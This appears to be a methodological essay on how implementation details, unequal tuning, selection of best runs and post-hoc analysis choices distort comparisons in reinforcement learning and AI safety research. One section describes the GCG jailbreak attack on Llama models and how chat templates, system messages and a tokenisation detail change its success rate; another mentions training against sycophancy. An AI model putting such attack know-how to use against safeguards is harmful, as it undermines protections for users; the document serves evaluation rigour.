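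Two implementations of the same baseline can perform very differently even with the same listed settings. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues ran three public versions of TRPO with the same hyperparameters. Their average rewards over five runs were 1939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, and 2674, 1303 and 2828 on Hopper, so the version that did worst on HalfCheetah did best on Hopper. PPO scored 2201 on HalfCheetah in the same experiments. A paper could have reported that PPO beat TRPO there by about 260 points or by about 2,000, depending on which TRPO code it used.

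PPO's reference code also changed over time. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Huang et al., ICLR Blog Track, 2022) traces its revisions. On the Atari game Breakout, PPO scored about 275 in the 2017 paper, 114 in OpenAI's benchmark of a 2018 revision, and 409 in a test of the last version, from 2020. Huang and co-authors needed the 37 details in the title to match that version. One is a small constant in the optimiser that the 2017 paper doesn't mention and that users could not change through the program's settings. The article aims at faithful reproduction, so it lists the details in the code but doesn't measure how much each one adds.

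These studies are several years old, but *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) found the same problem when it tested current versions of standard algorithms against one another. Even the high-performing versions of PPO differed significantly in nine games. When the researchers repeated an earlier study with a different version of the same algorithm, they reached the opposite conclusion.

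### Details in language-model training

When developers began using PPO to train language models from human feedback, they kept many of its implementation details and added others. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) documents overlooked details in OpenAI's 2019 code. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) then reproduced OpenAI's later work on summarising Reddit posts and listed more than 20 details in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

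Several of these details concern the marker that ends a text. Programs pad short texts with a filler marker so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and they ignore the filler during training. Many programmers use the end marker as filler, so the program also ignores the real end markers and the model never learns to stop. The reward model (the second model that scores the answers) gives a meaningful score only at the end marker, so an answer without one has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed score of −1, as they believe OpenAI had done. The fixed score also teaches the model to write summaries that fit within the length limit.

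A code detail can change the result of a comparison without improving the method. Huang and colleagues tested reward whitening, which rescales rewards within each batch. Models trained with it wrote shorter summaries, and an AI judge preferred those summaries less often. If one team uses whitening and another does not, part of the gap between their methods may come from the length of the answers.

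Many teams have since moved from PPO to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which needs no value network. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

GRPO now has dozens of variants. Verma describes every named variant as GRPO with one or two of five design choices changed. MC-GRPO, for example, replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with a related measure of spread. A change of this size would have gone unmentioned in PPO's original code, but now it often gets its own name and paper. Readers can then see the change, but they are also more likely to credit it with the paper's whole gain.

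The papers also give conflicting advice on whether to divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, while a variant called Dr. GRPO does not, to avoid a bias. If seven of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the one wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 with the division and −0.875 without it. If four of the eight are correct, each wrong answer gets −1 with the division and −0.5 without it. Dividing therefore gives more weight to prompts that the model almost always gets right or wrong.

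*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such choices separately in one program, on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and six mathematics benchmarks. The effects of most techniques depended strongly on the model, data and rewards. Leaving out the division helped when nearly all answers to a prompt earned the same reward. Averaging the loss over all tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), as a method called DAPO does, helped models fresh from pretraining but did little for models with further training. Combining PPO's ordinary objective with just two techniques beat both GRPO and DAPO. As in the PPO and TRPO experiments, a few details contributed more than the rest of a named method. However, all the experiments used one learning rate, and some of the techniques might rank differently at another.

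Overlong filtering, another component of DAPO, ignores answers that hit the length limit, whereas GRPO would penalise them. Several later projects adopted it. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), a paper on training a model to reason with tools, reports no benefit from the filter and a rise in the share of answers that ran too long. Liu and colleagues found that it helped on short and medium-length reasoning tasks but had limited value on long ones, which may explain the difference.

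The choice of training method can still matter more than the details. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained the same starting model with nine recipes and compared how well each taught it to answer from a supplied text instead of from memory. The five GRPO variants produced small gains. The researchers repeated two of them over four seeds, and those gains shrank until zero was within the margin of error. DPO gave the largest gains in every comparison. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several surprising claims about reinforcement learning, such as that one training example can work as well as a full dataset. Many held only when the model was already good at the task, whereas standard reinforcement learning worked in every setting tested.

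In safety training, too, a detail can determine whether a method works at all. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used GRPO to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In the first version, rewards rose briefly, then the answers became extremely short and training collapsed. Setting a minimum answer length made training stable. A team that used the first version as a baseline without investigating the collapse could have reported that GRPO fails at this task.

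### Details in the evaluation code

A safety score also depends on the program that tests the model. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GCG, a well-known method that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request. They changed only details that a careful researcher might set either way.

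The attack's success rate depended on the chat template, the layout and hidden markers that software puts around a user's message. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with the template recommended by Meta, the model's developer, and on 85% with the default template in a popular code library. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, reduced the rate from 77% to 71%. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, reduced it from 77% to 47%. With 100 test requests, a six-point gap would be within sampling error, but a 30-point gap would not. A new defence tested without a system message could therefore look 30 points safer than a baseline tested with one, even if the defence had no effect.

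Mistakes in attack code generally make models look safer, because a weakened attack succeeds less often. GCG tries to make the model begin its reply with a set phrase. Some models normally produce an invisible space before that phrase, so an attack that doesn't allow for the space has to force an opening the model is unlikely to produce. In a test on Llama-2-7B, Beyer and colleagues found that this error alone lowered the success rate by 28%. The space disappears when the program converts the output to readable text, so a researcher who reads only the replies will not see the problem. If safety training changes how a model usually begins its replies, an attack written for the original model may fail for the same reason, and researchers will then credit the training with stopping it.

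Most studies use another AI model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges on more than five million replies. The attack success rates differed between the judges by up to 25% for some attacks and up to 24% for some models, even though the models in one comparison all derived from the same original. The judges were stricter with some models than with others, so changing the judge can change which defence looks better. The team recommends reporting results from at least two judges and checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence.

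Beyer and colleagues also consider the objection that machine learning has advanced quickly despite flawed benchmarks. Large improvements can be visible despite considerable noise, and small datasets make research cheaper and faster. These points reasonably justify using rough tests to find promising ideas, but they give less support to a claim that one defence beats another by a few points when the two papers used different templates or judges.

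### When a detail belongs to the method

A defender of PPO could reply that its inventors released the additions along with the clipping, and that anyone who ran their code got the higher scores. On this view, the additions are part of the contribution, and testing PPO without them leaves out part of the method. The ICLR Blog Track article takes a similar position in practice, since it defines PPO as one particular version of OpenAI's code. It also argues that the clipped objective is worth having because it performs about as well as TRPO's with less computation. The experiments by Engstrom and colleagues don't contradict that.

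The disagreement largely disappears once a paper states which of two claims it makes. A recipe claim is that one complete program trains better models than another. To support it, researchers need a fair comparison of the two programs and a full description, or the code, so that others can use the recipe, but they don't need to know why it works. That may be enough for a developer who plans to adopt a safety-training recipe unchanged.

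A component claim is that one part of the recipe causes the improvement, for example that clipping is why PPO beats TRPO. Testing it requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces that part and keeps the rest the same. Knowing which part causes the improvement matters when people apply an idea in a new setting. Language models read tokens, so PPO's rescaling of robot observations has no direct equivalent there. Anyone who expected PPO to beat TRPO on language models because of its robot scores was assuming that the gain came from a part that would transfer.

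Researchers who test a component also have to decide which details the baseline should get. If a detail works equally well with both methods, as reward scaling does, both should have it. Other details are requirements of one method. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, because dropout makes the probabilities in PPO's ratio change from one calculation to the next. Leaving it on would test a broken version of PPO. Annealing is harder to classify. TRPO's main update has no learning rate to anneal, so Engstrom and colleagues invented the schedule for $\delta$, and it is debatable whether the result is still TRPO.

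An ablation can also give different answers depending on where it starts. Suppose that two details each prevent the same kind of instability. Adding either one to a bare program brings a large gain, but removing either one from the full recipe costs nothing, because the other still does the job. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) met a similar pattern in a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated. The study fitted a curve to each version's performance $r$ as the computing budget $C$ grew:

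$$r(C) = r_0 + \frac{U - r_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting performance, $U$ is the ceiling that training approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ controls how efficiently the model approaches the ceiling. When the researchers built up their recipe from a baseline, many of the better options raised both the ceiling and the efficiency. Removing components from the finished recipe one at a time barely changed the ceiling, although each component still seemed to improve efficiency. Researchers who tested the same components only in short runs could have mistaken faster learning for a better final model.

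A complete set of ablations often requires too many training runs, since each extra detail doubles the number of combinations. A safeguard that needs fewer runs is to use the same program for the new method and the baseline, changing only the component that the paper credits and retuning the learning rate for each. This would keep gains from other code details from being credited to the algorithm, though it wouldn't show how the component behaves in other recipes.

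## Unequal tuning and the bias of reporting the best run

Running two methods in the same program removes differences in code, but the researchers may still have tried 50 configurations of one method and only one of the other. Searching over configurations raises a method's score partly by finding better settings and partly by selecting runs that scored well by chance. The better settings are a real gain, but they make the comparison unfair if the researchers tuned only one method. Selecting lucky runs inflates the score itself, however well the baseline was tuned, so repeating the winning run with a new seed and new test questions would on average give a lower score.

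### The expected best of several scores

Suppose researchers try $n$ configurations that are all equally good. Each score is then a common average $\mu$ plus some luck, and the luck has standard deviation $s$. The best score is at most $x$ only if all $n$ scores are. For independent scores, the probability of this is

$$P(\text{best} \le x) = F(x)^n,$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that a single score is at most $x$. If the scores are normally distributed, the average of the best one works out as

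$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] = \mu + c_n s, \qquad c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\Phi(x)$ is the area under it to the left of $x$. The constant $c_n$ depends only on the number of tries. It is 1.16 for five tries, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 scores is therefore 3.7 points above the average. If a paper compares that score with a single run of an equally good baseline, it will report a gap of 3.7 points on average. The gap would be 5 points with 100 tries and 2.3 with only five, so even a small search is enough to distort the comparison.

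The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed, that the configurations are equally good, and that the researchers report the same score they used to choose the winner. The bias is larger if occasional runs score extremely well and smaller if scores are already close to the maximum. If some configurations are better than others, part of the 3.7 points is a real improvement.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because researchers usually test all the configurations on the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every score together, so it doesn't help one configuration beat the others. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the bias becomes $c_n s\sqrt{1-\rho}$. A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias, from 3.7 points to 1.9.

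If both methods get 20 tries and their scores are equally noisy, reporting the best run inflates both scores by the same amount on average, so the gap between them is unbiased. If one method is noisier, its score is inflated more. For example, if two methods have the same average score but standard deviations of 4 and 2 points, the noisier one comes out 3.7 points ahead on average after 20 tries each.

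### Separating better settings from luck

Real configurations differ in quality. Let their true averages vary with standard deviation $\tau$, and let luck add an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If both are normally distributed, the best observed score exceeds the average configuration by $c_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, which splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{c_n\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{better settings}} \;+\; \underbrace{c_n\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{luck}}.$$

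If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 2 points, the best of 20 configurations scores about 5.3 points above average, and half of that is luck. If the settings matter more and $\tau$ is 4, the best configuration scores about 8.4 points above average, of which only 1.7 is luck. Luck therefore inflates the best score most when the settings make little difference, because the configuration is then selected mainly for its noise.

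A team can remove the bias from selecting the best result by running the chosen configuration again and reporting only the new score. Chance also affects the new run, but that run had no influence on the choice, so on average its score matches the configuration's true performance. The team has to commit to reporting the new score, because running several fresh tests and reporting the best would bring the bias back.

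If a team uses the validation set to choose among trained models and scores the chosen one once on the test set, the test score is a fair measure of that model. It may still overstate how well the training method works, because the chosen model may have come from an unusually good seed. A claim about the method therefore requires retraining with new seeds.

Even retraining the winning configuration leaves out some of the variation, since a second search might have chosen different settings. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes an ideal procedure that repeats the whole search for every measurement. With $T$ trials per search and $k$ measurements, this takes $k \times T$ training runs, which is more compute than most researchers have. Retraining only the winning configuration takes far fewer runs and shows how good that configuration is, but not how reliably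 the search finds one like it.

A fresh test also does not correct for unequal tuning. In the example where $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 2 points, retesting would remove the 2.6 points due to luck but leave the other 2.6 points, which come from a search that the baseline did not get.

### The best of 2,000 trials

A drug-modelling project gives an example of a winner that failed its fresh test. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction*, Klamt, Nejdl and Tang (2026) trained models to predict which PROTACs, molecules that make a cell destroy a chosen protein, work on proteins absent from the training data. They measured success by the probability that a model ranks a working molecule above one that doesn't work, so guessing scores 0.5. A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.668 over ten seeds.

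The team then ran 2,000 trials to find a better configuration, varying 21 settings, including the model type and the encoding of molecules and proteins, and judged each trial on a single seed. The best trial scored 0.764, nearly 0.1 above the random forest. When the team retrained that configuration with five seeds, the average was 0.603, well below the random forest. The next nine configurations averaged between 0.659 and 0.679 after retraining, and none differed significantly from the baseline. If the team had stopped after the search, it would have reported a large improvement for a configuration that was actually worse than the random forest.

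Klamt and colleagues compare the fall of 0.161 with a common approximation for the bias, $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times the standard deviation, which gives 0.167 for 2,000 trials and a standard deviation of 0.043. The match is less impressive than it looks. The approximation is an upper bound, and the exact constant for 2,000 independent normal scores gives about 0.148. The standard deviation is also taken across different configurations, so it includes real differences in quality. The team attributes 28% of the variance to the type of model and another 26% to the encoding of the molecules. Its search program also concentrated on promising settings, so the trials were not independent, which is why the team calls the agreement only qualitative.

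Ordinary variation between seeds seems too small to explain the whole drop, because the five retrained scores had a spread of only 0.012. The winning trial may have been a rare accident, or conditions in the final test may have differed from those in the search, which stopped any trial after five minutes. Whatever the cause, the ranking of the top ten configurations in the search barely predicted their ranking after retraining (the rank correlation was 0.13).

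### Two audits of unequal comparisons

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured both effects of search in one of their own comparisons. Their program, Orcetra, tries many standard models on a table of data and keeps the best one. With a budget of 60 seconds per dataset, it had the best score on 57.1% of 513 datasets, compared with 21.6% for AutoGluon and 10.9% for FLAML, two established competing programs.

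They then found two faults in the comparison. Orcetra had chosen its model by test score, while the other systems chose theirs on training data and used the test set once. Orcetra also checked the time only between models and never interrupted a running model, so it used a median of 120 seconds per dataset, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and reran 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's share of wins on these fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it no longer beat either rival significantly. To measure how much choosing by test score had contributed, they recorded both the best test score in each search and the test score of the model they would have picked using validation data. On 104 datasets, using the second score instead of the first lowered Orcetra's share of wins from 37.5% to 32.7%, a difference of five datasets. They attribute most of the remaining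 fall to unequal computing time. They did not isolate this effect as cleanly, but FLAML's share of wins rose from 11.2% to 28.0% once every program had an equal share of the machine.

Choosing by test score raised Orcetra's accuracy by 0.27 percentage points on average, compared with the $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ bound of 1.30. The candidate models were scored on the same test rows, so they had much of their chance error in common. On two thirds of the classification datasets, choosing by validation score also selected the model with the best test score. The small bias still changed the number of wins, because the programs often had nearly equal scores.

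In the original comparison, Orcetra's lead over FLAML had a p-value of about $10^{-45}$, which did not reveal that the comparison was unfair. A significance test measures whether one program wins more consistently than chance would allow, and an unfair advantage on every dataset produces very consistent wins.

Published gains sometimes survive when the baselines are properly tuned. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, examined methods that use language models to classify items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations. Podstawski gave each of four low-compute baselines 50 tuning trials, chose settings using only validation data, and compared the baselines with the best language-model results in three published studies. The strongest baseline overall, which spreads predictions between linked items, came within 3 points of the published result or beat it on 15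 of 24 tasks. But the published result was significantly better on 12 of the 22 tasks where significance could be tested, and significantly worse on one.

That comparison somewhat favours the published results, because each published figure comes from whichever of several methods scored best on the test set. Podstawski also chose settings on the test set, as one study had done, and found that this added 0.30 points on average and 0.91 at most.

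In both audits, choosing by test score inflated accuracy by less than a point. The inflation can be larger in safety research, where test sets are often small compared with the 6,000 rows typical in Zhang and Zhao. With 100 harmful requests and a true failure rate of 20%, a score has a standard error of 4 points. The best of 20 equally good configurations could look up to 7.5 points safer than it is, although testing them all on the same requests would again reduce this somewhat.

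When researchers copy baseline results from an earlier paper, the baselines also get no tuning beyond what the earlier team gave them. Podstawski found that all 32 baseline figures in one table of a published study were identical to those in an earlier paper, and found no statement that they came from there. Copied figures may also not be comparable with the new results. Two papers using the same data split reported accuracies of 94.2% and 81.8% for the same method, and neither documented its configuration fully enough to explain the difference.

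### When the ranking depends on the budget

A best score is hard to interpret without knowing how many trials it took. Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed how to estimate what a smaller search would have found, using only the scores that the full search has already produced. Suppose that a team draws $B$ configurations at random and sorts their validation scores from lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to highest, $v_{(B)}$. The expected best score from a budget of $n$ trials is then

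$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right].$$

The term $(i/B)^n$ is the probability that $n$ draws, with repeats allowed, all come from the $i$ lowest scores. Subtracting $((i-1)/B)^n$ gives the probability that $v_{(i)}$ is the best score drawn. With a budget of one trial, the formula gives the plain average. As the budget grows, it gives more weight to the highest scores.

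In an invented example, two methods each get five trials. The steady method scores 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74. The sensitive method works well only with the right settings, and it scores 50, 58, 66, 74 and 80.

| Budget | Steady method | Sensitive method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trial | 72.0 | 65.6 |
| 2 trials | 72.8 | 71.7 |
| 3 trials | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| 5 trials | 73.6 | 77.3 |

Reporting only the best scores, 74 and 80, would make the sensitive method look better. It is better for a developer who can run as many trials as it took to get those scores, but a developer who can run only one or two would do better with the steady method.

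Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They trained a neural network and logistic regression, a much simpler method, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, running 50 trials of each. The best network reached 40.5% validation accuracy and the best logistic regression 39.8%, but with fewer than 10 trials, logistic regression had the higher expected score. Unlearning methods can also change rank depending on their settings.

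Dodge and colleagues also used the formula to estimate how much tuning lay behind some published scores. One paper had proposed DGEM, a method for judging whether one sentence follows from another. When Dodge's team ran its own search, DGEM needed about 20 trials to match its published accuracy, while a simple word-overlap baseline needed only two. With more trials, every method in that paper beat its published score, and which method did best depended on the number of trials. These estimates are rough because the original paper did not describe its search, so Dodge and colleagues had to choose the ranges of settings themselves. Such omissions were common. Of 50 papers they sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials.

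Giving each method the same number of trials is not necessarily fair either, because experience may already have narrowed one method's search range. A narrower range was enough to change the results for AdamW. A trial of a large model may also take far more compute than a trial of a small one. Dodge and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the search they did, and don't claim that any single budget makes a comparison of two methods fair.

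The formula has a small downward bias, and other researchers have proposed an unbiased version that draws scores without replacement. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, using simulated searches of 15 to 30 trials for a stronger and a weaker text classifier. The unbiased version ranked the weaker classifier first more often than the original did. The original's estimates vary less from one search to the next, and this outweighed their bias. When the budget equals the number of trials run, the unbiased version is the highest score observed, so the result also counts against the usual practice of comparing two best scores directly.

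Neither version removes selection bias, because both estimate the best *validation* score that a search would produce, and that score still includes the luck that helped the configuration rank first. A team that plots these budget curves still needs a fresh test of the configuration it chooses.

### When the conclusion depends on the search range

Two teams can run equally large searches and reach opposite conclusions because they searched different ranges. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* with rules for updating a model's weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for every weight. Adam divides each weight's update by a measure of the size of its recent gradients plus a constant, $\epsilon$, which prevents division by a number close to zero.

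The team first repeated a well-known image classification experiment. It tuned the learning rate, left $\epsilon$ at its default, and found that SGD was more accurate than Adam. When it also tuned $\epsilon$, Adam matched SGD. The scores varied little between repeated runs, so more seeds or a significance test would not have exposed the problem.

Adam's update rule helps explain the change. When $\epsilon$ is very large, Adam divides every update by almost the same number, so it behaves like SGD with momentum, which averages recent updates. Cooper and colleagues eventually searched values from $10^{10}$ to $10^{12}$, whereas the usual default is $10^{-8}$. These settings arguably switch off Adam's distinguishing feature, which is that it adapts the update to each weight. The wider search supports the claim that Adam can match SGD on this task when all its settings can be tuned, but it doesn't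 show that adapting the update to each weight is harmless.

Cooper and colleagues call the general problem hyperparameter deception. To define protection against it, they imagine an adversary who can choose search ranges and seeds, discard unwelcome results, and keep trying for a limited time $t$. A way of drawing conclusions is safe if the adversary cannot use it to support both a claim and its opposite within that time. The definition is useful even when researchers are honest, because they can choose a misleading range by accident.

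Their proposed defence divides one large random search into $R$ groups of $K$ trials. The researchers draw a conclusion from each group separately and accept it only if all the groups agree. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is safe if

$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}.$$

Here no permitted way of drawing random settings may be more than $e^\gamma$ times as likely as another to draw any given settings. The required number of groups grows only with the square root of the adversary's time, which favours the honest researcher, but it grows very quickly with $\gamma K$. If $e^\gamma$ is 2, each group has 20 trials and the adversary has time for 1,000 trials, the formula gives about 7,200 groups, or about 145,000 trials. The proof also doesn't apply if one permitted search includes settings that another excludes, as happened with $\epsilon$.

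For their own experiment, the team used a looser version. They shifted the range for $\epsilon$ until Adam's accuracy began to fall, then ran 200 random trials for each optimizer. A program then drew 11 results and took the majority verdict, repeating this 10,000 times. In 21% of the draws, the verdict was that SGD beat Adam, and in the other 79% it was that SGD did not. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would conclude that SGD is not better, while one who requires 80% would conclude nothing. Drawing no conclusion is reasonable when two optimizers perform almost equally well, but few papers report that result.

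The defence can reveal that a conclusion depends on luck within a search, but researchers still have to choose a sensible range to search. Cooper and colleagues recommend widening the range until performance starts to get worse at its edges, and explaining the choice. A team can follow this advice without using any of the logic. The researchers who compared parameter-efficient methods did so when they extended their grid of learning rates.

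### Starting models with scores that were too low

Poor settings can lower a baseline's score even if the baseline needs no training. Papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning usually compare a trained model with the same model before training. If the researchers test the starting model with an unsuitable prompt or temperature, it scores too low, and the improvement from training looks larger than it is.

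Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) looked for this problem in seven popular papers, several of which claimed that models improve at mathematics with random rewards or with no outside feedback. They compared each paper's score for the starting model with figures from the model's developer or from the standardised tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most papers, the starting score was far below these figures. In several, even the trained model scored lower than the properly measured starting model.

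They suggest several causes, including answer formats that the scoring program could not read, unsuitable temperatures, limits on answer length and prompts without worked examples. A researcher could correct all of these without training the models. Reinforcement learning may have partly taught the models to cope with the test format, which is much less impressive than teaching them to reason better.

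The best-known of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. It reported gains of 21.4 points from random rewards and 28.8 points from rewards for correct answers. It put the starting model's score at about 49%, while the standardised figure was 64.3%. If the trained models' scores are right and the starting score should have been 64.3%, the gains shrink to about 6 and 13.5 points.

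That calculation combines scores from two different test procedures, and a reader objected to this when the team posted its analysis online. The gains from training would be as large as reported if a better procedure added 15 points to every model, but much of the gain would disappear if it helped only the untrained model. Finding out which is true would require testing the models from before and after training under the same setup. The reader also questioned the 64.3% figure, because the developer's own report gave 55.4%.

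The team replied that the 55.4% was for the full set of problems, not the 500 in question, and that two other papers had measured about 64% on the same 500. It agreed that retesting every model under one setup would be ideal, but as far as it knew, the papers had not released their trained models, so it asked that future papers include each model's individual answers. It also defended the narrower claim that if better test settings can raise accuracy without training, a higher score after training doesn't establish that the model reasons better.

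The reader first took the analysis to mean that the papers were probably wrong, then suggested instead that they gave too little evidence for confidence in their conclusions. The comparison supports this weaker reading, because it shows that the published gains are unreliable but not what the correct gains would be.

Some comparisons also give the trained model more attempts at each question. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes papers that count a question as solved if any of $k$ answers is correct, but give the starting model a much smaller $k$. This is the best-of-$n$ problem again, applied to single questions. A model with a 30% chance of solving each question scores 30% with one attempt and 94% with eight, so unequal attempts alone could triple its score.

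## Analysis choices made after seeing the results

Researchers can count the trials in a hyperparameter search and allow for having kept the best, but they often have no such record of their choices about how to analyse the results. Even if a team compares two methods only once, on one benchmark with one metric, its chance of a false positive can be far higher than the p-value suggests if different results would have led it to a different comparison. The team may overlook this because it ran only one test and sees nothing to correct for.

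### One test out of many possible tests

Gelman and Loken (2013) make this argument in *The garden of forking paths*, using studies from psychology. They start from the 5% false-positive rate that a significance test is meant to have when two groups don't differ. That rate describes repeated experiments with different data, so it holds only if the researchers would have run the same test every time.

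The next premise is that a research hypothesis can usually be tested in more than one way. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a mathematics test about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. A difference found only among men or only among women would fit the hypothesis.

Researchers usually settle such details after looking at the data, when one analysis seems the obvious choice. With other data, another analysis would have seemed just as obvious. The chance of a false positive therefore depends on all the tests they would have run across the possible datasets, even though they ran only one.

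Let $y$ be the data, $\varphi$ the analysis choices and $T$ the test result. A researcher who fixes the choices in advance computes $T(y;\varphi)$. If the choices depend on the data, the result is $T(y;\varphi(y))$. Deliberate p-hacking, or fishing, means running many tests and reporting the best, $T(y;\varphi_{\text{best}}(y))$.

Choosing an analysis after seeing the results can raise the false-positive rate above 5%, even when researchers choose in good faith. Suppose a team scores two equally safe models on two independent, equally noisy benchmarks. It sees a larger gap on one, decides that this benchmark is the more sensitive measure, and tests only that gap at the 5% level. Although the team has run only one test, its false-positive rate is $1-0.95^2 = 9.75\%$, the same as if it had tested both gaps and reported the better result.

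In one published case, Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. When criticized, they replied that they had set out to test that one hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that a result for red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy also had more than one defensible way to choose which days to compare. They compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest.

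Gelman and Loken argue that researchers can fairly be criticised for analyses they never ran, because anyone who uses a p-value has already accepted reasoning about hypothetical data. Researchers can insist that they would have run the same test on any data, but outsiders can't check this without a plan written beforehand. Researchers can also reply that a paper should report what they found, not only what they expected. Gelman and Loken sympathise, but this reply makes the result exploratory, and the p-value loses its usual meaning. Their argument weakens the evidence for a finding without showing that the finding is false, and it matters little when effects are large and measurements are precise.

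A hyperparameter search is closer to fishing than to forking paths, because the researchers run every trial and can log it. Forking paths also involve the analyses a team would have run if the data had been different, and a log would not contain those.

### How quickly false positives accumulate

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulations to measure how a few common freedoms in analysis affect the false-positive rate. They drew all the data from one distribution, so every significant difference was a false positive. For each case, they simulated 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one permitted analysis was significant at the 5% level.

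| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Test two correlated outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop any one of them | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

The second row resembles training more seeds when the first batch is inconclusive. Checking more often raises the false positive rate. A researcher who started with 10 observations per group and retested after each new one, up to 50, got a false positive 22% of the time.

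Simmons and colleagues also used such freedoms in a real experiment with 20 students. They got the impossible result that hearing the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger by birth date ($p = 0.040$).

The simulated rates apply to a researcher who would find and report any significant analysis. If the results only partly influence a researcher's choices, the rate would usually lie between 5% and the simulated rates.

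### The choices in a safety-training paper

A team that compares two safety-training methods has at least as much freedom. The table gives invented examples in which seeing the results leads the team to make choices that favour the new method.

| Choice | What happens |
|---|---|
| Model | The gain appears on a large model but not a small one, so the team drops the small model as too weak to be informative. |
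| Benchmark | The methods tie on one set of harmful requests, and the team decides that the set is too easy. |
| Judge | Two AI judges disagree. The team reads some replies and trusts the judge that found a gain. |
| Prompt | The new method does badly without a system message, so the team adds one, as most developers would. |
| Checkpoint | Refusals peak halfway through training, and the team reports the model saved at that point. |
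| Stopping point | Five seeds give an unclear result. The team adds three more and stops when the gap is significant. |
| Metric | The average harm score barely moves but the share of fully harmful replies falls, so the paper leads with that share. |

Each reason may be correct, and a reviewer would probably accept any of them. With only two options for each choice, there are $2^7 = 128$ possible analyses, and the paper reports one of them.

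Testing a language model costs little, so researchers can also explore these options on purpose. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested models for anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls later estimates towards it. The experiment covered 2,430 specifications, which varied choices such as the model family, system prompt, question and treatment of outliers. Depending on the specification, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that all showed the effect and present their agreement as a robustness check.

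### Twenty tests and their corrections

Suppose that two methods are equally safe and that a team can compare them in 20 independent ways, each with a test at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Half of all false positives favour the baseline, and the team is unlikely to announce those as discoveries. The chance of at least one false positive in favour of the new method is $1-0.975^{20}$, or about 40%.

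Results from different analysis choices tend to agree, because two judges score the same replies and two benchmarks test the same trained models. If the 20 test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive in either direction is about 42%, compared with 64% for independent tests. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 16%, which is roughly what three independent tests would give and still about three times the nominal 5% error rate.

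Agreement between analyses is less informative when the new method was trained only once. If that run was lucky, the gain may appear on every benchmark and with every judge.

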